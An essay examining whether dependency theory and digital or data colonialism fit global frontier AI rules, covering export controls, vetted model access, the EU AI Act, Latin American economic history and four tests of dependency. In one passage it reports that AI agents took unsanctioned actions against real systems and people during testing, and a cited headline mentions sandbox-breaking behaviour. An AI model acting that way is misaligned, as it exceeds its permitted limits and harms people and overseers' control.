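# Dependency theory and digital colonialism as critiques of frontier AI rules

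## The complaint and the rules it is aimed at

Critics of the AI industry use dependency theory and the idea of digital colonialism to describe its dealings with poorer countries. Latin American economists and sociologists developed dependency theory after the Second World War. It describes a lasting structure in which one economy shapes and limits another's development. Digital colonialism is a more recent term for foreign control over a country's software, hardware and networks. The basic complaint about AI is that a country sends its data and cheap labour abroad, buys back the AI services that foreign firms build with them, and then obeys rules it did not write.

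Heads of state now make this complaint too. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said that a handful of conglomerates were appropriating the data of citizens, companies and public bodies without returning equivalent value. The Brazilian government (2026) headlined its account of the speech with his statement that when few control the algorithms, "it is not innovation, but domination". Dias (2026), in *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit*, reported the speech and the view of the Brazilian policy specialist James Görgen, who thought the summit's closing declaration left the Global South, meaning the poorer and formerly colonised countries, in "the role of consumer and data supplier".

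Other critics add points that Lula left out. Southern civil society groups add labour, minerals, land, energy and water to the list of what the South provides, and say the South has no voice in the result (Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance, *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, 2026). The columnist Imran Khalid argues in the Mail & Guardian that bodies such as the OECD and the G7 dominate rule-making, while developing nations mostly look on and then have to adopt the rules to keep their access to foreign markets.

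The complaint also circulates in China, one of only two countries that host frontier developers. A Fudan University scholar warned in Global Times' *Rise of new form of ‘digital colonialism’ in AI era* that developing countries may remain "customers, data sources and commodity suppliers". He blamed Western countries, above all the United States, and offered Chinese open-source models as part of the remedy. The civil society statement blames both American and Chinese corporations. The scholar's claims may be true, but they also promote Chinese models over their rivals, which is a reason to check each claim separately.

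### Supplier, customer, rule-taker

Critics argue that poorer countries supply data and labour, are customers of foreign AI firms, and are rule-takers, meaning they must live under rules they had no effective part in making. Critics tend to treat these as one claim, but they are three separate claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

The supplier claim depends on who does the work, on what terms, and who gets the gains. E-International Relations' *Tech Imperialism Reloaded* (2025) describes workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines who label data and screen disturbing material for as little as $1.50 an hour. Amitabh Kant, a former head of the Indian government's policy think tank, warned in New Delhi that companies refine their models on Southern data and could eventually sell them back at high prices, according to Outlook Business' *Global South Must Build Its Own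 Multilingual AI Models, Says Amitabh Kant* (2026).

That last step is already part of the customer claim, which depends on how hard it would be to replace a foreign provider. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, told the same summit that a ChatGPT subscription, at about $20 a month, is expensive for many Kenyans. That is a real grievance, but a high price doesn't make customers dependent on a service if they have good substitutes.

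To assess the rule-taker claim, one has to know who helped write the rules and who must comply with them. A jurisdiction that buys AI or supplies labour for it can also make rules for it. The European Union buys American AI and writes binding rules for the firms that make it. Kenya, a standard example of a labour supplier, is drafting some of the most demanding obligations on AI providers among the twenty jurisdictions surveyed in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

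### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. During training, the developer supplies vast quantities of text and other data, and a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to what the developer wants. When the model is run, computers use the finished weights to calculate an answer to a user's question, without changing the weights.

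Both operations need compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them, but training a frontier model needs an enormous amount at once. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many, so a developer who wants to finish in three months needs nearly 13,000 such chips running continuously. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere both fall below the threshold, according to the estimates that Schwab and colleagues used.

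A developer can release a model in two ways. With an open-weight release, anyone may download the weights and run the model on their own hardware, and the developer cannot recall it. Otherwise, the developer keeps the weights private and users reach the model over the internet, through the provider's servers. The provider then sees each request, sets the price and can refuse to answer. Access can also stop, as it did in June 2026, when two models from the American company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were suspended.

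### What the rules do, and to whom

Here, "frontier rules" means the laws, export controls, agreements and company policies that apply to frontier models because of the harm those models could do. The rules differ considerably in whom they affect.

Some rules put duties on developers, and the EU's AI Act imposes the heaviest. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, and providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can demand documents, examine models and order corrections, and WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at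 €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, is lighter. Frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, in which six American companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, is lighter still. It creates no legal requirement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

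None of these rules places obligations on a user in Nairobi or São Paulo, but they may still affect that user. If a developer changes the model itself to comply, everyone gets the changed model. Schwab and colleagues report that analysts disagree about how often this will happen. Some expect firms to keep one model and vary only the paperwork from market to market. Others think the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself and so become the worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it.

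Export controls affect foreigners much more directly. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a US licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt if someone files monthly reports. So a Brazilian company has to wait for US permission before it can fill a data centre in São Paulo with these chips, while an American company building next door does not. The same rule requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre, anywhere, that rents out more than a set amount of computing power to companies from countries under a US arms embargo. China is the main target, but the embargoed countries also include Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

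The United States has loosened its controls on exporting models, unlike its controls on chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule restricting exports of certain model weights. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the November rule formally removed the control, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

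Vetted access is mostly company policy. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5.2 is open to the general public, and its filters block most biology research and tasks such as writing software exploits. Mythos 5.2 goes to organisations that Anthropic has approved, although large corporate customers can use it without approval inside a code-scanning product, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Security firms apply through a programme with three tiers, and what they may do depends on their tier.

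Foreign users have to ask for access under this kind of rule. An earlier scheme for sharing the Mythos models had no Indian members at first. Nasscom, India's software industry association, reportedly wrote to Anthropic that Indian companies maintain code used around the world and should be included. Anthropic widened access in June to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including India, and by November a Jaipur email company had announced that it had Mythos 5.2, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026). Rich countries also have to ask, and the EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos 5 only in September, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026).

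International commitments are currently the weakest of these rules. Dias reads the New Delhi Declaration, which closed the February summit, as closer to a statement of principles than to regulation. It covers AI in general and binds neither developers nor users. Some proposals are firmer. The 2025 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* models an international agency and a chip agreement on the institutions that govern nuclear technology. Such a treaty would affect every country that wanted chips.

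### The reasons behind them

Proponents justify the rules as a way to prevent serious harm, not to keep anyone subordinate. California's legislature was concerned that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks through "both malicious uses and malfunctions", and named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The statute counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. The European Commission lists similar risks and adds harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

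These worries have some basis in recent events. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each described AI agents that had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during testing. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. They also explain that so many of the duties fall on developers because training determines a model's dangerous capabilities. Every product later built on the model inherits those capabilities, so a regulator who looks only at the product acts too late.

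The argument for vetted access is that cybersecurity is "inherently dual use", as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) puts it. The skill that lets a defender find and fix a flaw also lets an attacker exploit it, so Anthropic blocks most such work by default and lifts the block for people it has checked.

The case for chip controls is more mixed. Officials justified the November rule on national security grounds, citing the risk that chips sold to the five named countries would end up serving China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) places the rule within a larger geopolitical effort to limit the compute available to Chinese companies, which is at least as much about rivalry as safety. But there is also a pure safety argument. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments may one day agree that they must restrain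 AI and find that they no longer can. It lists the rapid growth in the number of AI chips in smaller countries as one worrying trend, though it concedes that nobody knows how much spread of hardware would be too much. This argument is awkward for a poorer country, since buying chips is also the obvious way to stop renting compute from foreigners.

### Why this is not the ladder-pulling charge

The dependency critique differs from a more familiar accusation, that the leaders are pulling up the ladder behind them, though the two are easily confused. The image comes from the nineteenth-century German economist Friedrich List, who thought Britain had grown rich behind tariffs and then preached free trade to everyone else. In AI, the accusation is that the states and firms at the frontier write rules that stop others from reaching it. Khalid comes close to making this accusation when he says Western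 and Chinese bodies design standards to protect their own industrial strengths.

This complaint is about a barrier, so removing the barrier would resolve it. It is weak against SB 53, because the law's duties begin only at a scale of training that hardly anyone reaches, and the legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It is stronger against the chip licences, because a Brazilian buyer faces an obstacle that an American buyer in Brazil does not.

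The dependency critique concerns the relation between the two sides, which could persist even without a barrier. The $200 million partnership that Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced in May 2026, for example, offers grants, technical support and free use of Anthropic's models to health, education and economic programmes in low- and middle-income countries. It shuts nobody out, but *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) suggests that this kind of philanthropy may add a new layer of dependency unless it also pays for independent evaluation and for testing tools that work with any company's model. A clinic that builds its records around a donated service is better equipped than before, but it would struggle to replace the supplier.

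The two charges can conflict. The Fudan scholar argues that broad security restrictions push countries to develop their own substitutes. If he is right, a barrier can weaken dependence in the long run, even if it does harm in the meantime. India's campaign for Mythos shows that, conversely, gaining access can leave dependence in place. Indian firms got in, which should please someone worried about ladders, but an American company decided to admit them and wrote the conditions, which will trouble someone worried about dependency.

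So the dependency critique can still hold when a rule keeps nobody out, but the dependence of poorer countries is not enough to show that the rule is at fault. If every frontier rule disappeared tomorrow, data workers in Kenya would presumably earn what they earn now, and a ministry that relies on an American model would go on relying on it. The rules are part of the problem only if they deepen that dependence, for instance by making the foreign provider harder to replace or by giving it, or its government, new power over the people who use its models.

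## What dependency theory claims and how to test it

Dependency theory grew out of evidence that Latin America had benefited much less from technical progress in industrial countries than the standard nineteenth-century view of world trade implied. On that view, Latin America should produce food and raw materials for the industrial countries. It did not need its own factories, because technical progress would make European manufactured goods cheaper and so benefit everyone who bought them.

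The Prebisch-Singer thesis is the claim that the prices of raw materials tend to fall, over the long run, relative to the prices of manufactures. Two United Nations economists, the Argentine Raúl Prebisch and the German-born Hans Singer, argued for it at almost the same time. Toye and Toye (2003), in *The Origins and Interpretation of the Prebisch-Singer Thesis*, date the English versions of both texts to May 1950.

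### Falling terms of trade

A country's terms of trade are the price of its exports divided by the price of its imports. Suppose a country sells copper and buys machines, and copper loses 1 percent of its value against machines every year. After fifty years, a shipload of copper buys only about 60 percent (0.99^50) of the machines it used to buy, so the country must ship 65 percent more copper to import the original number. If its miners have become 1 percent more productive each year, they can just about manage that without working longer hours, but fifty years of improvement in the mines have benefited the foreign buyers of copper and brought the miners no extra machines.

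The country can still get richer if it sells enough. If it ships 3 percent more copper each year, its total exports will buy more than two and a half times as many machines after fifty years, despite the falling price. *Beyond the Stereotype* (Kvangraven, 2020), a defence of dependency theory, says that Prebisch and Singer knew this and thought the purchasing power of total exports mattered more than the price ratio.

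The 1 percent is only a little steeper than the historical figures in *The Economic Development of Latin America and its principal problems* (Prebisch, 1950), which used British import prices to stand for raw materials and export prices for manufactures. On an index set at 100 for the late 1870s, the quantity of manufactures that a given amount of raw materials could buy fell to about 86 just before the First World War and 64 in 1936–38, or by roughly 0.75 percent a year. By 1946–47 it had recovered slightly, to 69. Prebisch regretted that the price indexes took no account of quality. Machines were usually a good deal better in 1937 than in 1877, while copper was much the same, so the figures probably exaggerate the loss.

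Prebisch found the decline puzzling as well as unfair. Productivity had grown faster in industry than in farming and mining, so manufactures should have become cheaper relative to raw materials. In his example, output per worker rises by 20 percent in raw materials and 60 percent in industry, and the two sectors contribute equally to the finished product. If prices fall in line with costs, both groups of producers can buy 40 percent more finished goods. But if industrial incomes rise by 80 percent, faster than industrial productivity, while incomes in raw materials rise by only 20 percent, the raw-material producers can buy just 12 percent more and the industrial producers 68 percent more. Both groups still gain in this example, so Prebisch objected to how the gain was divided.

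Prebisch explained the unequal division by what happens in booms and slumps. In a boom, raw-material prices rise faster than factory prices, partly because mines and farms take a long time to expand. Industrial profits rise too, and workers in the industrial countries, who have unions and can choose between competing employers, take part of those profits as higher wages. When the slump comes, they refuse to give the wages back. The pressure to cut costs then shifts to the suppliers of raw materials, whose workers are mostly unorganised and can't resist it. Raw-material prices fall by more than they rose in the boom, and the gap widens from one cycle to the next. He didn't think stronger unions on the periphery would be enough to stop this. If wages there held firm, unsold stocks would pile up in the industrial countries, which would buy less until incomes on the periphery fell anyway.

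Prebisch and Singer also had other explanations. People spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, so demand for many raw materials grows slowly. A few large firms often dominate an industrial market and can hold their prices up, while farmers compete with thousands of others. In *The Distribution of Gains between Investing and Borrowing Countries* (1975, a reprint of the 1950 article), Singer also argues, against the common opinion, that trade matters no less to poor countries than to rich ones, even though poor countries trade less in absolute terms.

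Prebisch concluded that Latin America had to industrialise. He wanted the region to trade more so that it could pay for machinery, though people sometimes suppose he wanted it to withdraw from world trade. He also warned against building factories just to become self-sufficient.

Later research gives the price thesis partial support. Harvey, Kellard and colleagues (2010), in *The Prebisch-Singer Hypothesis*, examined 25 commodities from the seventeenth century to the twenty-first and found a significant downward trend in eleven of them over all or part of the period. In *Long-Run Commodity Prices, Economic Growth, and Interest Rates*, Harvey, Kellard and colleagues (2017) combined commodities into a single index, which trended downwards over the whole industrial age, with breaks. But Jacks (2019), in *From Boom to Bust*, found that inflation-adjusted commodity prices had risen modestly since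 1950. Jacks compared commodities with consumer prices in general, not with manufactures alone, so the comparison isn't quite the same as Prebisch's, but the rise still runs against what Prebisch would have predicted.

Whether a study finds a decline depends heavily on the dates it covers. Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, explains that most studies found a decline until the late 1990s, when commodity prices were unusually low, and that China's rapid industrialisation then drove prices up. He notes that Jacks's index, updated to 2024, was still lower than in 1980. A long decline has therefore been common, but it is not a law, and a government could easily have relied on one for thirty years and been wrong.

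This weakens dependency theory less than one might expect. Kvangraven points out that Prebisch and Singer thought the problem was caused by what poorer countries produced and with what technology, and that falling prices only made it worse. She also cites studies that find poorer countries' terms of trade still falling, even though many of their exports are now manufactures. If those studies are right, a country's bargaining position matters more than whether it exports raw materials or manufactures.

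### How one economy conditions another

Latin American countries industrialised after the Second World War, mostly by taxing imports so that local factories could make the goods instead. By the 1960s many economists thought the policy had disappointed, because foreign companies owned many of the factories and the machinery still came from abroad.

In *The Structure of Dependence* (1970), the Brazilian economist Theotonio Dos Santos defined dependence as a situation in which the development and expansion of one economy condition another. He agreed that all trading countries affect each other, but said the relation becomes one of dependence when some countries can expand under their own power and others can expand only as a reflection of that expansion. The effect on the dependent country may be good or bad in the short run, so an export boom there doesn't refute his account. He was describing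 the lasting structure that other writers call dependency.

Dos Santos distinguished three historical forms of dependence. Under colonial dependence, European merchants and states controlled trade with the colonies and monopolised their land, mines and labour. Financial-industrial dependence took hold at the end of the nineteenth century, when investors from the industrial countries put money into mines and plantations abroad, and whole regions came to specialise in a single export. Technological-industrial dependence emerged after the Second World War, when multinational companies built factories in poorer countries to sell to people there.

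Dos Santos thought that dependence continued in a new form after a country built factories, and that this form reproduced itself in several steps. New factories need foreign machines, and the country needs foreign currency to buy them. It earns that currency from its old exports, so it has to preserve the plantations and mines, along with their owners' political power and the low wages they pay. Low wages keep the home market small, which makes it hard to start a local machinery industry. Large foreign companies hold the patents and often refuse to sell their machines outright. Instead, they charge royalties or bring the machines in as their own investment. As profits and royalties flow out, the country runs short of foreign currency, so it borrows or invites in more foreign companies.

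He backed this up with figures for American companies. Between 1946 and 1967 they brought about $5.4 billion of new capital into Latin America and sent about $14.8 billion of profits home, or $2.70 for each dollar they brought in. This ratio doesn't prove much. By Dos Santos's own account, the companies took out about 10 percent of the value of their investments each year. Anyone who invests $100 and withdraws $10 a year will have withdrawn $210 after twenty-one years, even if the investment greatly benefited the host country. To show that Latin America lost, he would need to know what it would have produced without the foreign factories, or with local ones.

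### Where the surplus goes

Other dependency theorists thought the outflow of wealth mattered most. The American economist Paul Baran argued in 1957 that poor economies stagnated because richer ones extracted their surplus, which is roughly what an economy produces beyond what it needs to keep going. Andre Gunder Frank, who popularised the argument, called the result "the development of underdevelopment". He thought the process that had made Britain rich had also made Chile and Brazil poor, so they were not at an early stage of the path Britain had taken.

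This broke with earlier Marxists as well as with mainstream economists. Palma (1978) recounts in *Dependency* that Lenin and Rosa Luxemburg expected colonial powers to hold back industry in their colonies, but thought the colonies could industrialise once they were free. But Latin America had been independent for more than a century and was still exporting raw materials.

The Brazilian Marxist Ruy Mauro Marini gave the most detailed account of how the surplus moves. *Dialectics of Dependency* (Marini, 2021), an English translation of his essay from the early 1970s, starts from the Marxist idea that the value of a good depends on the labour it takes to make. A country that makes things others can't easily make can sell them above their value. Its customers then hand over part of what their own workers produced for nothing in return. Marini called this unequal exchange.

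Marini thought exporters in the poorer country mostly responded to their lower profits by getting more out of their workers rather than by investing in better technology. They could make them work harder or longer, or pay them less than they needed to stay healthy. He called this super-exploitation, and argued that it was possible because the employers' customers lived abroad. A car manufacturer in a rich country has some reason to want workers in general to earn decent wages, because workers buy cars. A Brazilian coffee planter who sold to Europe had no such reason, as long as there were always new workers to replace those who wore out. But low wages left the country without customers for any industry it might have started, and so more dependent on exports than before. Marini concluded that "the fruit of dependence can therefore only be more dependence", and that only a change in the relations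 of production could end it.

Most economists reject the theory of value behind this argument, and without it there is no obvious way to measure how much value a country transfers abroad. But the argument about wages doesn't depend on that theory. Exporters who sell only abroad have less reason to care what local people can afford. Whether they respond by holding down wages or by investing is an empirical question, and the answer varies by country.

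### Growth within dependency

Fernando Henrique Cardoso, a Brazilian sociologist who later became president, thought the world Frank and Marini described was already disappearing. He and the Chilean sociologist Enzo Faletto had argued in a book that dependency took different forms in different countries, partly because of which local groups held power. He restated the argument in a 1972 article.

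Cardoso, in *Dependency and Development in Latin America*, starts from the shift of foreign investment into manufacturing. Manufacturing made up only 7 percent of American direct investment in Latin America in 1929, but 34 percent by 1968, and nearly 70 percent in Brazil and Mexico. A company that mines copper for export can operate even if the people around the mine are poor, but Volkswagen needed at least some Brazilians to prosper so that they could buy its cars. Cardoso therefore rejected Frank's phrase and argued that dependency and development could occur together, as they had in parts of Latin America.

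Cardoso still called these economies dependent, because the machines that make other machines, and the technology behind them, stayed in the rich countries. A Brazilian car factory could grow only by going back to foreign suppliers, and foreign companies used their lead in technology to keep control. The growth was also uneven. People attached to the foreign companies did well, including local partners, much of the middle class and some of the workers, while the rest of the country became what he called an internal colony. He therefore thought it was a mistake to picture a united nation resisting a foreign power, since a good part of the nation had interests tied to the foreign companies.

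Marini had called Frank's formula "impeccable", and on his view a dependent country can't develop without breaking with the existing system. Cardoso's view allows such a country to grow quickly for decades, so testing it means looking at who shares in the growth and who controls the technology. Rising incomes are strong evidence against Marini but almost none against Cardoso, which is one reason arguments about "dependency theory" so often end without agreement.

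Kvangraven tries to say what the whole family has in common. She describes it as a research programme, a set of related theories that share a core and may disagree about the rest. It has four tenets:

1. Researchers should study development globally and historically, and should not treat poor countries as late starters on a common path.
2. Capitalism tends to widen the gap between countries, and a theory has to explain why.
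3. What a country produces, and how, matters a great deal for its development.
4. Countries on the periphery face constraints that others don't, such as an inability to borrow abroad in their own currency.

Many economists would accept one or two of these tenets, but Kvangraven thinks the combination makes the approach distinctive. The second tenet is the bold one, and she takes it to mean that catching up is difficult and unlikely for poor countries, not impossible.

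### Dependence without domination, and the reverse

Dos Santos and many others use "dependence" for nearly everything described so far. It helps to separate four relations, because each can exist without the others.

Interdependence is mutual reliance that would harm both sides if it ended. France and Germany, for example, sell a great deal to each other. Both would suffer badly if the trade stopped, so neither could threaten to stop it without also putting itself at risk.

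One country depends on another when it relies on the other much more than the other relies on it. Luxembourg imports most of its electricity, much of it from Germany, and couldn't easily replace that supply, while losing Luxembourg as a customer would barely affect Germany. But Luxembourg is one of the richest countries in the world, so this dependence has hardly stunted its development, and contracts and European law prevent its suppliers from cutting it off arbitrarily.

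In dependency theory, dependency is a feature of a whole economy, and a country can suffer from it without relying on any particular partner. A country that exports coffee might sell to hundreds of competing buyers and get its machinery from a dozen countries. It could replace any one of them within weeks, and none of them could give it orders. But its growth may rise and fall with demand in rich countries, its railways may run only from the plantations to the port, and its landowners may block every policy that would help a factory get started.

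The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that one party dominates another when it has the power to interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, whether or not it ever does. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master could interfere at any time. A small country could be prosperous and trade very little with its large neighbour, and still be dominated if the neighbour could close the small country's only harbour without answering to anyone.

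These relations have different remedies. A dependent country needs other suppliers, or at least a reserve to live on while it finds them. More suppliers would not help the coffee exporter, which has to change its own economy. The small country with the harbour needs something that limits what its neighbour may do, such as a strong ally or a treaty that a court can enforce.

### Could the theory be wrong?

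In 1975 the economist Sanjaya Lall, who was sympathetic to much of the school, asked what the word "dependence" added to the analysis. According to Kvangraven, Lall argued that the concept is useful only if it identifies features of poorer economies that richer ones don't have, and if those features harm development. He thought dependency theorists had met neither condition.

Dependency theorists struggle to meet the first condition. Frank treated reliance on exports as a mark of a dependent economy, but plenty of rich countries rely on exports. The Canadian economist Harold Innis argued that his country would go on exporting raw materials and importing manufactures, capital and technology, and that industry would never transform it. Canada did go on exporting a lot of raw materials, and it became rich. The theory can also become circular if it blames a country's poverty on dependence but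 has no evidence of dependence other than that poverty. Kvangraven concedes that the criticism is fair for some of the literature, including Frank's work.

Still, Lall's first condition seems a little too strict, because whether a feature is harmful can depend on the setting. Canada and Bolivia have both relied on foreign machinery, but a country that can borrow in its own currency and staff its own laboratories is in a much better position to do so. A defender of the theory can argue that a combination of features does the damage, provided she specifies the combination in advance. Lall's second condition is harder to dispute, since it is not clear why anyone should mind dependency if it doesn't hurt anyone.

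South Korea is the usual counterexample, along with Taiwan and Singapore. It was a poor former colony in 1960 and is now a rich exporter of advanced technology, which Marini's version of the theory seems to rule out. Kvangraven replies that South Korea dealt with the problems that dependency theorists describe as it developed. Japan had built up industry in colonial Korea to integrate the two economies, and had allowed a class of Korean industrialists to form. After independence the government protected its markets and paid for foreign licences so that Korean firms could own the factories. For years the country imported much more than it exported. Most poor countries can't do that for long, but South Korea had access to plenty of foreign finance, largely for Cold War reasons.

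She contrasts this with Indonesia, where manufacturing grew from about 9 percent of the economy in 1960 to 24 percent in 2012. But Japanese companies using Indonesia as a base drove much of the export boom of the 1980s, and the technology stayed Japanese. Indonesia is still a net importer of advanced technology. The two countries would seem to be developing in the same way if one looked only at the number of factories.

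This is a plausible account of both countries, but it makes the theory more modest. If foreign money and a determined government could break the pattern in South Korea, then dependence doesn't always produce more dependence. Explaining each escape after it has happened is also risky, since almost any country that succeeds will turn out to have had some special advantage. Singapore is even harder for the theory to explain, because it became rich while relying heavily on foreign multinationals. The version of the theory that remains defensible is closer to Cardoso's view that dependency is a common pattern with identifiable causes, and that some governments have found ways out of it.

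### Two attempts to escape in computing

India and Brazil tried to reduce their reliance on foreign computer companies, and the results give some idea of the benefits and drawbacks of such a policy.

In the 1960s IBM supplied most of India's computers, many of them old models that it had reconditioned and rented out. A 1973 law required most foreign companies to reduce their share of their Indian subsidiaries to 40 percent. IBM insisted on full ownership everywhere it operated, and the government turned down the concessions IBM offered instead. IBM left in 1978, while its British competitor ICL accepted Indian shareholders and stayed.

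The political scientist Joseph Grieco, who studied the dispute, thought it showed that a poorer country could gain bargaining power against a multinational. Part of the reason was that IBM had more competitors than before, and cheap microprocessors allowed a small firm to build a computer from parts sold by many suppliers. Indian officials had also learned enough about computers to take advantage of these changes. A state company took over maintaining the IBM machines, and public and private Indian firms began to sell their own small computers.

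Under this policy, Indian customers often had expensive, outdated machines and could wait a long time for permission to import better ones. The government began to relax the rules in 1984, and IBM returned in 1992 in a joint venture with India's Tata. The policy left the country with engineers who could work on many kinds of machine, and people sometimes credit it with India's later success in software. But the software industry grew mainly by selling services to foreign clients, and it grew fastest after the government had opened up.

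Brazil went further in the late 1970s, when its government reserved the small-computer market for Brazilian-owned firms, while IBM continued to dominate in large computers. A 1984 law extended this policy for eight years. The sociologist Peter Evans, who wrote several studies of it, saw real achievements. By the mid-1980s local firms had about half of the Brazilian computer market, employed thousands of engineers and technicians, and were particularly good at automating banks, which needed systems that could cope with very high inflation.

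But a personal computer in Brazil could cost two or three times as much as in the United States, and smuggling flourished. Companies in other industries complained that they were paying for the computer makers' success. The American government opened a trade case in 1985 and later threatened tariffs on Brazilian goods. A new Brazilian president began to dismantle the policy in 1990, and the reserved market ended in 1992. Many of the local manufacturers closed or partnered with the foreign firms they had been set up to replace.

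Both countries came to depend less on IBM and more on foreign chip makers, because their firms assembled computers around imported chips. One would expect this from Cardoso's argument about machines that make other machines. It was still an improvement, because several companies sold chips, which made it easier to change supplier. It is harder to say whether the improvement outweighed the drawbacks. To judge that, one would have to compare Brazil in 1990 with how it would have fared under a different policy, such as protecting its firms for a shorter time and making them export, as South Korea did. Comparing it with Brazil in 1975 isn't enough, because computers spread everywhere in the meantime.

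### Four tests

These writers' arguments, and the objections to them, suggest four tests for any relation that critics describe as dependency, though no single author above proposes all four.

1. Asymmetry. Ending the relation must cost one side much more than the other. The volume of trade is a poor guide to this, because what matters is how quickly each side could find a replacement. India's position improved when IBM's competitors offered it alternatives, even though it was still buying foreign technology.

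2. Conditioning of domestic choices. The relation must affect what the weaker country produces, whom it trains or which policies it can adopt, and not only what it buys. This is the core of Dos Santos's definition. Good evidence would be a policy that a government wanted and had to abandon, as Brazil came under pressure to do, or an industry that failed to develop because of the relation. Rich countries adapt to foreign economies too, so Lall's demand for a comparison applies here.

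3. Harm compared with a feasible alternative. The country must be worse off than it would have been under some other arrangement that was actually open to it. Dos Santos's figures on profits fail this test, because they don't include any alternative. A comparison with a world in which every country owns the best technology fails it too, since nobody was offering that.

4. Self-reinforcement. The relation must make itself harder to leave as time goes on. In Marini's account, low wages shrink the home market and so increase the need to export. South Korea's foreign licences worked the other way, because Korean firms learned from them and came to need them less.

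A relation is dependence if it passes only the first test and dependency if it passes all four. Dependency in this sense should worry anyone, including people who reject Marxist economics. Whether a relation is also domination is a separate question about what the stronger side is free to do, because a country may be at another's mercy long before it suffers any harm.

For AI, asymmetry depends on how hard it would be for a ministry to switch models and how much the provider would lose if it did. Domestic choices are affected if, for example, foreign firms' needs determine how a country uses its engineers and power stations. A test of harm should compare a foreign frontier model with an open-weight model, a smaller local one or no AI at all, since few countries could build a frontier model themselves. Falling AI prices improve the buyer's terms of trade, the opposite of what Prebisch complained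 about, though a cheap service can still be hard to leave. Self-reinforcement may be the most important of the four for AI, because a provider that learns from its users could become harder to replace the more they use it. Writers on data colonialism are also concerned with this possibility.

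## Data colonialism and digital colonialism

Data colonialism and digital colonialism are two theories about different victims. The sociologist Nick Couldry and the media scholar Ulises Mejias, who developed the theory of data colonialism, argue that companies everywhere are turning human life into data for profit. Michael Kwet, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on technology in South African schools, developed the best-known account of digital colonialism. He is concerned with the American corporations that own the software, hardware and networks the Global South relies on.

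An American warehouse worker whose employer tracks every movement is a victim of data colonialism, but not of digital colonialism, because no other country is involved. A South African school whose only computers are donated Microsoft machines may suffer from digital colonialism even if they send no data abroad. Many real cases involve both, which is probably why people conflate the two terms.

The terms "digital colonialism" and "data colonialism" are older than ChatGPT. Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, trace "digital colonialism" to a 2013 book by Roberto Casati and to later critics of Free Basics, a Facebook programme that gave people in poorer countries free access to a small part of the internet. Jim Thatcher and two colleagues proposed "data colonialism" in 2016, but only as a metaphor, whereas Couldry and Mejias mean it literally.

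### Human life as the thing taken

The Berkman Klein Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, quotes their definition of data colonialism as "an emerging social order, specifically for the appropriation of human life" through digital data. By "human life" they mean ordinary things, such as what people buy and read, how they move and whom they know.

Couldry and Mejias side with historians such as Sven Beckert, who thinks slavery and colonial plunder were at the core of capitalism, rather than with traditional Marxists, who treated them as a primitive stage that industrial capitalism left behind. The colonies supplied resources for European industry, and American cotton planters pioneered the close control of workers that factory owners later wanted. Economic historians still disagree about how much colonial profits contributed to industrialisation, but the argument requires only that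 the contribution was substantial.

In *Making data colonialism liveable*, Couldry and Mejias (2019) argue that data doesn't exist until someone arranges to record it. They therefore reject the popular comparison with oil, which was in the ground before anyone drilled for it. To get data, companies have to reorganise people's lives, so that a taxi ride becomes a booking in an app and a lesson becomes a session on a learning platform. These companies include device makers, platforms such as Google and Tencent, data brokers, and ordinary businesses that monitor their own operations. Couldry and Mejias expect people's relations with these companies to become as normal as the relation between worker and employer.

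The companies then treat what they record as theirs. In a 2024 article based on their book *Data Grab*, Couldry and Mejias call platforms "data territories", where the owner automatically captures everything people do and has exclusive control of the resulting data. The companies justify this by appealing to convenience and progress, much as colonisers appealed to civilisation. Couldry and Mejias see the same attitude in AI developers who treat everything humanity has produced as "fodder" for their models.

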